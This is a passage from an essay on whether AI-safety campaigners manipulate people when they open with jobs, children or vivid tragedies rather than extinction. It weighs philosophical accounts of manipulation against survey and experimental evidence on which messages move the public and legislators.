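Keith Dowding asks when persuasion is certainly not manipulative. Part of his answer, as Noggle reports it, is that persuaders should offer the reasons that convinced them and appeal only to emotions they share, for the same reasons. A politician who fears immigrants because they may vote for his opponents breaks this rule if he tells voters to fear them as criminals. Nora also breaks it if she asks the union to support a testing law to protect jobs when she supports it because she fears extinction. But these conditions are sufficient, not necessary, for persuasion to be free of manipulation. If Nora openly presents both her own reasons for the bill and the members' reasons, they will support it on different grounds, and it would be strange to accuse her of manipulating anyone.

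Michael Klenk suggests that people manipulate when they don't care whether their method shows the audience a reason. On this view, a campaign that tests forty slogans and keeps the one with the most sign-ups, without asking why it won, would be manipulative even if nobody involved wanted to deceive.

### Methods that would fail if people knew about them

The publicity test avoids the problem of definition by checking whether a practice could survive exposure. Kant proposed a version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle has to stay secret to succeed. He didn't think passing the test proved a policy just, because a sufficiently powerful ruler can announce anything. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked people to choose the principles for society's main institutions on the understanding that everyone would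 know them. Neither was writing about persuasion by campaigners. Breakey's "sunlight test" is closer to Nora's case, since he objects to Anna's method partly because it couldn't work if Bob understood and consented to it.

Whether a tactic would still work if it were public depends on how much has to be disclosed. Police can announce that a road has hidden speed cameras without saying where they are, and the cameras still slow the traffic. Similarly, a recruitment funnel might still work if people generally knew that AI-safety groups use job-loss videos to find recruits, even if a notice on each video would put some viewers off.

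Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it could be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly, and even to teach some people what one shouldn't teach others. He saw that this doctrine would do harm if it became popular, and concluded that its believers should keep it fairly quiet too. Bernard Williams later called such views "Government House utilitarianism", after colonial rulers who decided what their subjects ought to believe.

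Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), arguing that if an act's consequences make it right or wrong, and secrecy changes the consequences, then secrecy can sometimes make an act right. They think our distaste for this idea is useful, because societies generally do better when people are open, but they don't accept it as proof that secrecy is always wrong. Anyone who judges acts purely by their results will find this argument hard to reject. But Singer's own practice is more open than his theory requires. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he argued that comfortable people ought to give away far more than nearly anyone does, then recommended a much lower public standard because the demanding one would put people off. He adjusted his message to what people would accept, but he explained this in the same book, and the lower standard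 doesn't depend on hiding the higher one.

Sidgwick's argument also holds only if the secret is kept, which is easier for a single act than for a mass campaign. If each of 200 talks had a 1% chance of exposing a hidden purpose, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. In any case, the people who design funnels for AI safety have published their plans, and a journalist would need only minutes to find Brinkman's remarks about luring people in.

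### John's case against openness

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John uses the example of climate science and denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023) sets out John's argument one virtue at a time in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*.

John argues against sincerity, saying that a scientist speaking as a scientist should report what meets her field's standards, whatever she privately believes. On his view, if unreviewed evidence convinces her that climate change will be worse than feared, she shouldn't announce it in her professional role. This gives Nora a better excuse for leaving out her 30% estimate than the Overton window does, because the estimate is a personal judgement that no field has certified. The argument gives her a good reason to omit it when she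 speaks on behalf of a scientific body. The reason is much weaker when she speaks for herself, because she can say the estimate is her own.

John objects to transparency because most people have a naive picture of how science works, so seeing how scientists actually work can make good science seem corrupt. When climate scientists' private emails became public in 2009, phrases such as "hide the decline" looked like evidence of fraud, though investigations found none. He objects to full honesty about uncertainty because it can stop people from acting on what scientists do know. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking, because the villagers won't come for one. The villagers end up believing something true and important, that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading.

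Many advocates probably see themselves as that shepherd. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, gives two reasons why they should hesitate. Well-leading can't work if the audience knows about it, and it relies on the audience already trusting the speaker, whereas the audience in John's own example starts out suspicious. AI-safety advocates face suspicion too, as Marx's article on the industry's motives illustrates. Experts who expect laypeople to panic can also be wrong about them for decades. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of American doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without evidence, that the news would drive patients to suicide.

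Moore doesn't expect the public to check the science either. People rely on others to check it for them, such as journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups they trust. A union branch that can't assess Nora's 30% could ask its own research officer to look into it, but only if she has told the branch about it.

Figdor replies more directly that John forbids wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as tools for producing some benefit. The shepherd treats the villagers' beliefs this way, and it makes no difference that one of the beliefs he gives them is true. *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (Williams-Jones, 2026) argues more broadly that authorities owe the public transparency whether or not it wins them trust. If that is right, evidence that openness sometimes reduces trust would not remove the obligation.

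Even John's view gives advocates less freedom than they might hope. He accepts honesty as the default, and his ban on wishful speaking would stop Nora from presenting a contested forecast as established science, however useful that belief would be.

### The course, the quiz and the tragedies

These accounts disagree about three methods that supporters of gentle openings have proposed: Brinkman's job-loss course, his deepfake quiz, and the use of vivid tragedies. Trippenbach and colleagues write that such stories of real harm are useful for raising concern "regardless of how common they may be". The table applies each account to the methods as their inventors describe them.

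| Account | Job-loss course | Deepfake quiz | Vivid tragedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misleading | About its purpose, until the last part | About its purpose | Yes, if the story works by making the harm seem common |
| Bypassing reason | No | Mostly no, though it gives no reasons either | Partly, through a mental shortcut |
| Faulty mental state | No, if the career advice is sincere | No, if the test is fair | Yes, if the campaigner thinks the fear excessive |
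| Hidden influence | Open argument, hidden aim | Hidden aim | Open story, unnoticed effect |
| Publicity test | Probably passes | Doubtful | The grief survives exposure, the inflated estimate doesn't |
| Wishful speaking | No, if the ending admits its uncertainty | No | Yes |

The course does best because it argues for its conclusion. Its weak point is the invitation, which promises only career advice. A sentence on the sign-up page would fix this: "The last part explains why we think the same trends could kill everyone." Someone who read that could still want the career advice, so the course probably passes the publicity test.

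A notice wouldn't solve the problem with the advice itself. An organiser who thinks everyone will probably be dead in ten years can't consistently regard retraining as the answer to the learner's troubles. Soares, for example, has stopped saving for retirement, so he would be poorly suited to write that part of the course. If the organisers think careers hardly matter, they are encouraging a concern they consider misplaced, which begins to look like manipulation on Noggle's account. They can avoid this by saying that the advice makes sense if the world goes on much as before. If they filled the half-hour with advice they knew to be worthless, the promise would become a lie.

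The quiz gives people no arguments, good or bad. Noggle distinguishes a trick, which changes what people think, from a trap, which changes their situation. The quiz is closer to a trap, because a person who wanted to see whether she could spot a deepfake ends up on a mailing list about existential risk. The order of the screens matters more than their content. If people see their score first and can then choose whether to leave an address for a named organisation that says what it will send, nearly every objection disappears. If the site withholds the score until they enter an address, it pressures them as well as concealing its purpose. A designer could also make the pictures unfairly hard, so that almost everyone fails and feels alarmed. The quiz would then fail Noggle's test as well, because the designer would know that the alarm came from the choice of pictures.

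Vivid tragedies are judged most harshly, although they involve no hidden organisation and no surprise ending. Trippenbach and colleagues give two explanations of why such stories work, and the moral verdict depends on which one applies. If a parent is moved because she can imagine losing her own child, her overestimate of how often it happens is a side effect that the campaigner foresees but doesn't need. If she is moved because the story makes such deaths seem common, the campaigner is relying on her false belief to move her, and telling the story fits Saul's definition of deliberate misleading. A campaign that tells one true story after another to create that impression also closely matches the case of John's epidemiologist.

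Dowding's rule counts against the campaigner even if, as an advocate might argue, AI is dangerous enough to justify the parent's level of fear and she is only afraid of the wrong thing. The campaigner fears superintelligence but uses a chatbot to frighten her, much as the politician presents his fear of hostile voters as a fear of crime. The parent will also act on her fear of the chatbot, perhaps by taking away her child's phone.

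The campaigner could make the stories acceptable with small changes. He could say how many cases he knows of and admit it if nobody knows the rate. He could also use the story to support a claim that one case can prove. A single death can show that a product can contribute to a suicide and that its safeguards failed, which may be enough to justify a cheap safety rule, but it can't show that the average teenager is in danger. The phrase "regardless of how common they may be" is harmless in a campaign for such a rule, but misleading in one that asks parents to be afraid because of how often this happens.

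### The same methods in a company's hands

Suppose an AI company offers anxious workers a free half-hour course with useful advice on keeping their jobs. The course also explains how AI works, how earlier machines created new kinds of work and how engineers test models before release. It ends by concluding that fears about AI are overblown and inviting learners to a longer course. The company hopes they will oppose regulation after taking the longer course. The company also runs a deepfake quiz to collect addresses, and pays for a film about a child whose rare disease a chatbot identified, regardless of how common such cases are.

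Almost any AI-safety advocate would probably complain about this. If he objects only that the company's conclusion is false, he has no objection to its method and should answer its arguments. If he feels that the company has taken advantage of worried people, he has to explain why his own side hasn't done the same.

He could point out that the company profits from its message. That is a real difference, and a good reason to want to know who is behind a course. But it supports disclosure by everyone, since advocates have salaries, donors and convictions that learners might want to know about too. He could also say that warnings and reassurances aren't equivalent, because a false alarm about extinction does less harm than false comfort. This is a reasonable argument for issuing a warning on weaker evidence than a reassurance would need, but it doesn't justify making the warning misleading.

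The symmetry test checks only for consistency, so someone who is happy for both sides to use propaganda will pass it. It is most useful for sorting methods, because it shows advocates which of their own they can defend. Many advocates could probably accept the company's course if the sign-up page named the company and stated the course's conclusion, but they would still object to the film.

Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong, but believing that everyone's life is at stake may not be enough to justify it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few people would blame him, but she is about to commit murder and he has already tried giving her reasons. Nora's parent has done nothing wrong, and nobody has tried giving the parent reasons yet.

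High stakes also multiply the damage from a method that backfires. Let S be the value of preventing extinction, g the amount by which a misleading method raises the chance of preventing it if nobody finds out, b the amount by which exposure would lower that chance, and d the probability of exposure. If M is the moral cost of misleading people, and stakes can outweigh such costs, the method is justified only if

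S × [(1 − d)g − db] > M

When S is enormous, M hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on whether the bracket is positive. If exposure would do five times as much harm as success would do good, the bracket turns negative once the chance of exposure passes one in six. The method then makes extinction more likely, and the larger S is, the worse a mistake it is to use it.

An executive at the company can reason the same way. He may sincerely believe that AI will cure cancer and that every year of delay means millions of deaths. If high stakes excuse Nora for misleading the parent about AI, they excuse him too, and the parent can't tell which of them to believe.

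## Whether talk of extinction moves people or repels them

If Nora could tell the parent about extinction without hurting her campaign, she would have no practical reason to leave it out. Talk of extinction might simply move people less than talk of jobs or children, in which case Nora should spend most of her time on those subjects but could still mention extinction. Or it might put people off, so that they do less than if she had never come. Only the second possibility gives her a practical reason to leave extinction out entirely, but most of the evidence that advocates cite for doing so concerns the first.

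### A contest between eighteen messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The researchers kept the messages to a similar length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

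This method is called maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to score it is to take the number of times people picked a message as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose ten people all see the same four messages:

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
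| Jobs | 6 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |

Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores add up to zero, and some messages must come out negative even if all of them are excellent. For example, 30% of people might sign a petition after reading the jobs message and 28% after reading the extinction message. If everyone noticed that difference and ranked the messages accordingly, jobs would score +1 and extinction −1. The scores would be the same if the extinction message persuaded nobody.

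The test measures which messages people prefer. The researchers wanted to know what would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. But people are often wrong about what would persuade them to act, and picking a message is much easier than acting on it. People can also find a message compelling without believing it, or believe it and find it dull.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also scored very well, and more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and its highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain a result this consistent.

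The choice of messages might explain some of this, though. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one line about an AI that had been "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was about zero. One clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than the wording, but they also called for testing many more messages.

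The result fits their theory that reminders of death make people defensive, but the weapons messages fit it less well, because they also concerned mass death and still did better than the messages about extinction, inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that news about global security raised the weapons messages' scores. That may be so, but it still suggests that people will listen to a frightening message if it seems close enough to real life.

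Campaigners for AI have found something similar. For *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), the consultancy Teneo's report on how to win the British public over to AI, pollsters tested messages in a randomised survey of 2,004 adults. A modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service did better than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society. Fear of death can't explain that result, because those visions were of a good future. People may discount enormous claims about AI, whether good or bad.

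If vagueness is the problem, a speaker can use more vivid stories. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about an identifiable victim made people more concerned about AI. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, the vividness of the stories explained the increase. The most compelling story involved a catastrophic danger, a nerve agent designed by an AI, and had one identifiable victim. But nobody has died in an AI takeover, so a speaker who wants a victim for a story about extinction has to invent one, and the audience will know that the victim is invented.

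Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The foundation already favoured campaigning on everyday harms, and the result supports that strategy. But the researchers take extinction risk seriously and had no obvious reason to want the theme to fail.

### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, used a better method to find out what a message does. In a trial published in March 2026, its researchers measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. They assigned people to groups at random, so that differences between groups would come from what people read and not from who they were. They also pre-registered the trial, recording their plan in advance so that they couldn't quietly switch to whichever analysis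 gave the most striking result.

On the trial's index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm against the most mobilising one, and the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. If the scores are relative, extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harms. That ratio would be the same whether reading about the environment made an extra 7% of people willing to act and reading about extinction an extra 1%, or the figures were 21% and 3%. Nora can use the index to rank the harms and get some idea of the distances between them, but not to work out how many supporters she would lose by choosing the wrong one.

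By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention because it is an action, even if it takes only a moment. The result shows that many people will sign when given a reason and a petition. But because the figure covers all participants, whichever harm they had read about, it doesn't show that extinction was a bad reason to give.

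The smaller gaps in the ranking may also be unreliable. Social Change Lab had planned experiments with eight groups. If the final trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people. At that size, with a quarter of people signing the petition, a difference of less than roughly six percentage points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance. I'd put more weight on the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking than on the gap between jobs and relationships.

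Social Change Lab described its plans and asked for $52,750 in a proposal on Manifund, a site where charitable projects look for funding. The proposal had raised nothing by early December 2025, so the money for the trial probably came from elsewhere. The lab's funders over the previous year included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, and its founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. Given this background, a sceptic might find it suspicious that the paragraph on environmental harms did best. Random assignment and pre-registration make it hard for researchers to skew a result afterwards, but people who care about the environment might still write a better paragraph about it.

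The two studies found different best topics. Jobs did best in the American study, which didn't test an environmental message, and only moderately well in the British one. But extinction ranked at the bottom in both, and because the studies used different methods with different weaknesses, this is fairly good evidence that extinction is a poor opening subject for an average member of the public. It isn't evidence that extinction repels anyone. If zero on the British index means no effect, extinction's score of 14 means that reading about it made people slightly more willing to act.

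Advocates of messages about everyday topics also cite what people do outside surveys. Early in 2026, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project, while PauseAI's London march drew about 300 people. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, since signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. The townspeople also had a specific project to stop and local officials who could stop it. It is much harder to find the right official to prevent superintelligence, which would discourage even people who found the warning completely convincing.

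### Whether the public is becoming more worried

Trippenbach and colleagues also found no strong evidence that three years of warnings had made the public more worried about extinction. They cite the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries and describe concern as steady at around 60%. Some advocates cite the same survey to claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

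A single survey can't show a two-year trend, so whoever calculated the fall from 67% to 36% must have compared the survey with an earlier one, and the two may have asked different questions or offered different answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone who compared an older total with the new figure for "very concerned" would report that concern had nearly halved, even if nobody had changed their mind. Whether or not something like this produced the fall, the figure is too doubtful to base a strategy on.

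Our World in Data warns that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. The few polls available show no sign of a collapse in concern. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. In Britain, the share of adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose slightly, from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. The British question covers every kind of risk, so it is weak evidence about extinction in particular.

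American polling should worry anyone who wants to keep AI risk out of party politics. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Three years earlier, conservatives had been slightly more likely than liberals to worry about the end of humanity. A message that persuades people on average could therefore be persuading only one side.

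The cause of the rise is also unclear. Quinnipiac published its poll on 30 September 2026, after weeks of news about rogue AI agents and warnings from inside AI companies. People may have responded to the warnings, to the incidents or to their own experience of much more capable systems. But many people were already worried the year before. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Two months after that poll, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

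These numbers make it hard to argue that most people find the idea absurd, but they don't show that people think about it much. When researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any answers, only about 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change and 42% mentioned nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.

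People who agree don't necessarily share Nora's picture of the danger. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Most also don't want what MIRI or PauseAI wants. In the same poll, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

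### Looking for a backlash

Critics such as Marx say that stories about extinction distract people from the harm that AI companies are already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three pre-registered experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about different dangers.

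Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which still worried participants more overall. The experiments had so many participants that a large distracting effect would probably have shown up. This is the best evidence that Nora can mention extinction to the parent without making the parent care less about chatbots.

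The experiments don't fully answer the critics' complaint. A person can worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so extinction could still crowd out other harms there. The experiments also measured worry shortly after people had read some headlines. They didn't test whether the worry lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

A much smaller study looks more encouraging for people who want to warn the public directly. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson reports a pilot in which 100 participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about these risks, including 21% who were much more concerned. 80% became more supportive of federal regulation, including 32% who became much more supportive.

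With 100 people, the 79% could easily be eight points too high or too low. A bigger problem is that people were reporting how their own opinions had changed. Someone who is asked whether they are more concerned about a terrible danger, right after reading several paragraphs about it, can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A fairer test would compare readers with similar people who had read something else, without asking either group whether they had changed their minds. Wilson also has a stake in the answer, since the post argues that AI safety needs a mass movement.

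Wilson's result is compatible with the other studies, in which messages about extinction did poorly. The message about extinction could have made nearly everyone in Wilson's pilot a little more worried, and a message about jobs could still have worried them more. In that case, the studies would support a speaker who opens with jobs and mentions extinction later much more than one who never mentions it.

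### What impresses legislators

The evidence about legislators looks different. ControlAI, with three full-time staff, used arguments about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Politicians don't usually back something in public if they expect voters to laugh at it.

It is harder to say how much the talk of catastrophe contributed. ControlAI counts its own supporters, and the legislators who agreed to meet were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Some may have signed because a well-prepared visitor politely asked them for something small. A politician can also support safety measures because of bioterrorism or child protection while thinking extinction far-fetched. To measure the message's effect, ControlAI would have to compare similar legislators who had heard different arguments.

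Soares's evidence is even more selective. He and Yudkowsky collected warm endorsements for their book from well-known people, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. But publishers send books to people who might like them, and they don't print the replies of those who didn't. Not every endorser accepted the argument, either. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination and still thought precautions were sensible. His endorsement supports Soares's claim that officials will listen to the full warning, but it also shows that they can listen without being convinced.

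How much the story of the elected official who told a dinner party that superintelligence frightened him more than terrorism shows about officials in general depends on how many similar conversations took place. Suppose only one official in ten privately fears superintelligence, and Soares meets a hundred of them over several years. He will come away with about ten such stories. The other ninety officials may change the subject, and people don't retell those conversations. The same selection problem applies to the story of the congressional office that reportedly took someone less seriously after they had mentioned extinction.

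Still, even one true story can refute the once-common claim that no official will take extinction seriously, on which some advocates based their whole approach. Stories can't establish that most officials will respond well, but an advocate dealing with a legislature may not need most of them. A message that strongly persuades 5% of people and bores everyone else is a poor basis for an advertising campaign, but 5% of the House of Commons is more than thirty MPs, easily enough to ask questions, request debates and put forward a bill.

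Advocates need different evidence about the public and about legislators. For the public, they need to know a message's average effect on large numbers of people, preferably measured by what those people do. For legislators, they need to know who becomes a committed supporter, how much time and money it takes to find them, and whether the attempt puts off colleagues whose votes the advocates will need later. ControlAI or a similar group could find out by requesting meetings with two hundred legislators, choosing at random which half would hear about extinction first, and counting speeches, questions and votes over the following year.

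Success with legislators may depend on the public anyway. PauseAI recalls a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but said she couldn't act without public support. PauseAI concludes that somebody has to build a constituency of voters who care about existential risk, but voters who care about AI for other reasons might also give her the support she needs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A legislator who wants to pass a testing law therefore mostly needs people to care more about something they already favour, and worries about jobs or children could do that, but winning support for an international halt requires voters who understand why anyone would ask for one.

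None of these studies tested what Nora is most likely to do if she takes the third view, which is to give a talk about jobs that includes a plain sentence about her larger fear. A simple experiment could test this. One group would read a message about jobs, another would read the same message with the sentence added, and a third would read a message entirely about extinction. All three groups would then be invited to sign the same petition. If about a quarter of the first group signed, the researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points. The total, about 3,300 people, is slightly fewer than Social Change Lab recruited for its trial.

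## Whether people who come for one worry go on to the larger one

Messages about jobs and children may attract more people than messages about extinction, but the stepping-stone plan works only if those people later come to worry about extinction too. Suppose the parent who came because of chatbots is still worried only about chatbots a year later. Nora has gained a supporter for child-safety laws, which is enough for the regulatory plan, but Brinkman's funnel has failed with this parent.

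### A year at PauseAI

The fullest account from someone who tried this comes from the PauseAI campaigner who described the protest against Google DeepMind in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. The campaigner, who spent about a year at PauseAI Global, at first believed that people who supported a pause for any reason would eventually come to worry about extinction risk. They drew the analogy from veganism, where, in their view, people who give up animal products for the environment usually come to share the moral concerns as well. Since more people would listen to other worries about AI, starting with those seemed more efficient than opening with extinction.

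The plan failed earlier than expected because hardly anyone came. PauseAI got the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but there was "literally" zero uptake. A few media campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. The campaigner still isn't sure why. PauseAI gained no victories or momentum to build on, and the campaigner came to think that any momentum would have taken it in the wrong direction anyway. The campaigner now wants the threat of extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does.

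This account is believable partly because the campaigner had hoped for the opposite. But it provides almost no evidence on whether people move from one worry to another, because no artists came who could have moved. It is limited evidence that a shared grievance doesn't guarantee recruits, since Facebook shows most posts to only some of a group's members. If 2,000 artists saw the material and none responded, the true response rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (a standard rule of thumb is three divided by the number of people), or 120 recruits from the whole group. A pause may also have been the wrong thing to offer. An artist whose pictures a company has already used for training might want payment or a right to refuse, and a halt to more powerful future systems provides neither.

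PauseAI's Australian branch has had less trouble attracting people with other worries. In the discussion of *existential ai safety needs an effective social movement*, one of the branch's founding directors estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The branch tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. The estimate doesn't show how many members have changed their minds, since the other half may have been worried about extinction when they joined. The branch could find out by asking new members what worries them most, then asking again a year later.

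### The comparison with vegans

The campaigner's premise about vegans has some support. *Insect Consumption Attitudes among Vegans, Non-Vegan Vegetarians, and Omnivores* draws on earlier research to conclude that vegetarians typically link new concerns to their earlier ones over time. Faunalytics' *A Qualitative Study Of Vegetarian Motivations*, a summary from a research group that serves animal advocates, describes a similar pattern among 33 people on an online message board. But only one of them had started mainly because of the environment, so the study offers little evidence about the path the campaigner had in mind.

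Studies of current vegetarians also miss the people who gave up. *Reduce by How Much?* (Cameron, Wilks and Jaeger, 2023) cites an estimate that as many as 84% of people who become vegetarian go back to eating meat. Motives may affect who stays. Time reported a survey of 246 vegans in which those with ethical reasons had kept to the diet for about eight years on average, and those with health reasons for about five and a half. If people who never acquire a second motive tend to drop out, studies of those who remain will overstate how many people acquire one.

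Someone who goes vegan for the environment is already doing what an animal advocate wants. An artist who backs a pause because of copyright would likewise be doing what PauseAI wants, so the campaigner's analogy was reasonable for that plan. The analogy fits Brinkman's job-loss course much less well, because a learner who picks a safer career has done nothing about extinction.

### Small requests and larger ones

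Psychologists have spent sixty years studying a related effect, called foot-in-the-door, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported it in 1966. In one of their experiments, 17% of Californian householders who had received no earlier request agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front garden. Among householders whom the researchers had first asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, about 47% agreed. The petition and the sign were about different subjects, which should encourage anyone who plans to use one worry to lead people to a larger one.

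Later results have been more modest. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) combined the available studies and found a correlation of only 0.17 under the best conditions. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) used 37 results from studies of requests for help and estimated the effect at 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). If 25% of people would agree to the larger request without preparation, the 1984 estimate implies an increase to about 38%, and the 2024 estimate implies an increase to about 43%.

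Those gains are useful if they are real. Half of the results that Ferguson and colleagues used came from samples of 74 people or fewer. One of their statistical checks suggested that researchers had left some failures unpublished, although correcting for this didn't shrink the estimate. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct repeat of the original study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

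Ferguson and colleagues included only studies that measured both actions in a single session, but a funnel may take months. The delay may not matter much. Dillard and colleagues found that the time between requests made no difference. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) tried a two-day gap and a different person making the second request, and agreement rose in all but one of their conditions.

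A bigger difficulty is that the effect seems to work only when the first request asks people to do some good. Dillard and colleagues found that it worked only for causes that help others, and that it depended on whether people got an incentive for the first step. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* gives the usual explanation, that people feel committed by a first act only if they chose it freely and had no reason for it beyond goodwill. People would take Brinkman's course for their own benefit, so this explanation gives no reason to expect them to then do something for humanity. A petition to protect children fits the research better, but a token act of support can also lead to slacktivism, in which people who have done a little feel free to do nothing more.

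Outside the foot-in-the-door studies, doing one good deed has little effect on whether people do another. Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect close to zero in other experiments on this question. *More Green Than Gray?*, a pre-registered analysis of 38 studies with 26,613 participants, looked for spillover from one environmentally friendly behaviour to others. It found only weak support for it, even though behaviours such as recycling and saving energy are much more alike than job loss and extinction.

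All this research is about what people do, but a funnel also has to change what they believe. The householders with the ugly sign already thought that road accidents were bad. A union member who goes from worrying about automation to worrying about extinction has to accept a disputed claim about what future AI systems will do, and having agreed to an earlier request is no evidence for that claim.

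The research on requests doesn't particularly favour starting small either. In the door-in-the-face technique, a person makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for less. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) reports that using the technique has a correlation of 0.14 with agreement to the smaller request and 0.08 with carrying it out. Dillard and colleagues had found this technique and starting small about equally weak. Nora could therefore ask the legislator for an international halt before she asks for a testing law, and expect that order to help about as much as the reverse.

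### Asking people to eat less meat

Animal advocates have long argued over whether to ask people to eat less meat or to give it up. Faunalytics' *"Reduce" Or "Go Veg"?* describes a test outside a student café in Ottawa. Researchers showed passers-by a video and asked them to pledge either to cut down on meat or to stop eating it. They also gave each person a voucher for the café, which let them see what people actually ordered.

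Far more people were willing to pledge to cut down on meat (59.4%) than to stop eating it (15.4%). But only 31.7% of those who pledged to cut down then ordered a meatless meal, compared with 47.8% of those who pledged to stop. That works out to about 19 meatless meals from pledgers per hundred people asked to cut down, and about 7 per hundred asked to stop. When people who refused to pledge are included, 25.8% of those shown the video about cutting down ordered a meatless meal, compared with 18.9% of those shown the video about stopping.

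The popular request did better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, partly because only 617 of the 833 participants used their vouchers. Among people who saw no advocacy video, 22% to 23% ordered a meatless meal, so neither video clearly changed what people ordered.

Other studies point in the same direction but are inconclusive. Faunalytics' *"Reduce" and "Eliminate"* describes an experiment with 3,076 people in which articles asking readers to eat less meat and articles asking them to stop eating it both lowered the amount people reported eating for up to five weeks. In a later experiment, summarised in Faunalytics' *Meeting Meat Eaters Halfway*, readers of an article about cutting down reported eating 7–9% less meat five months later. Readers of an article about stopping reported eating 2–4% less, which was too small a drop to distinguish from no change. When the researchers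 repeated the experiment with a larger, nationally representative sample, neither article reduced meat eating overall.

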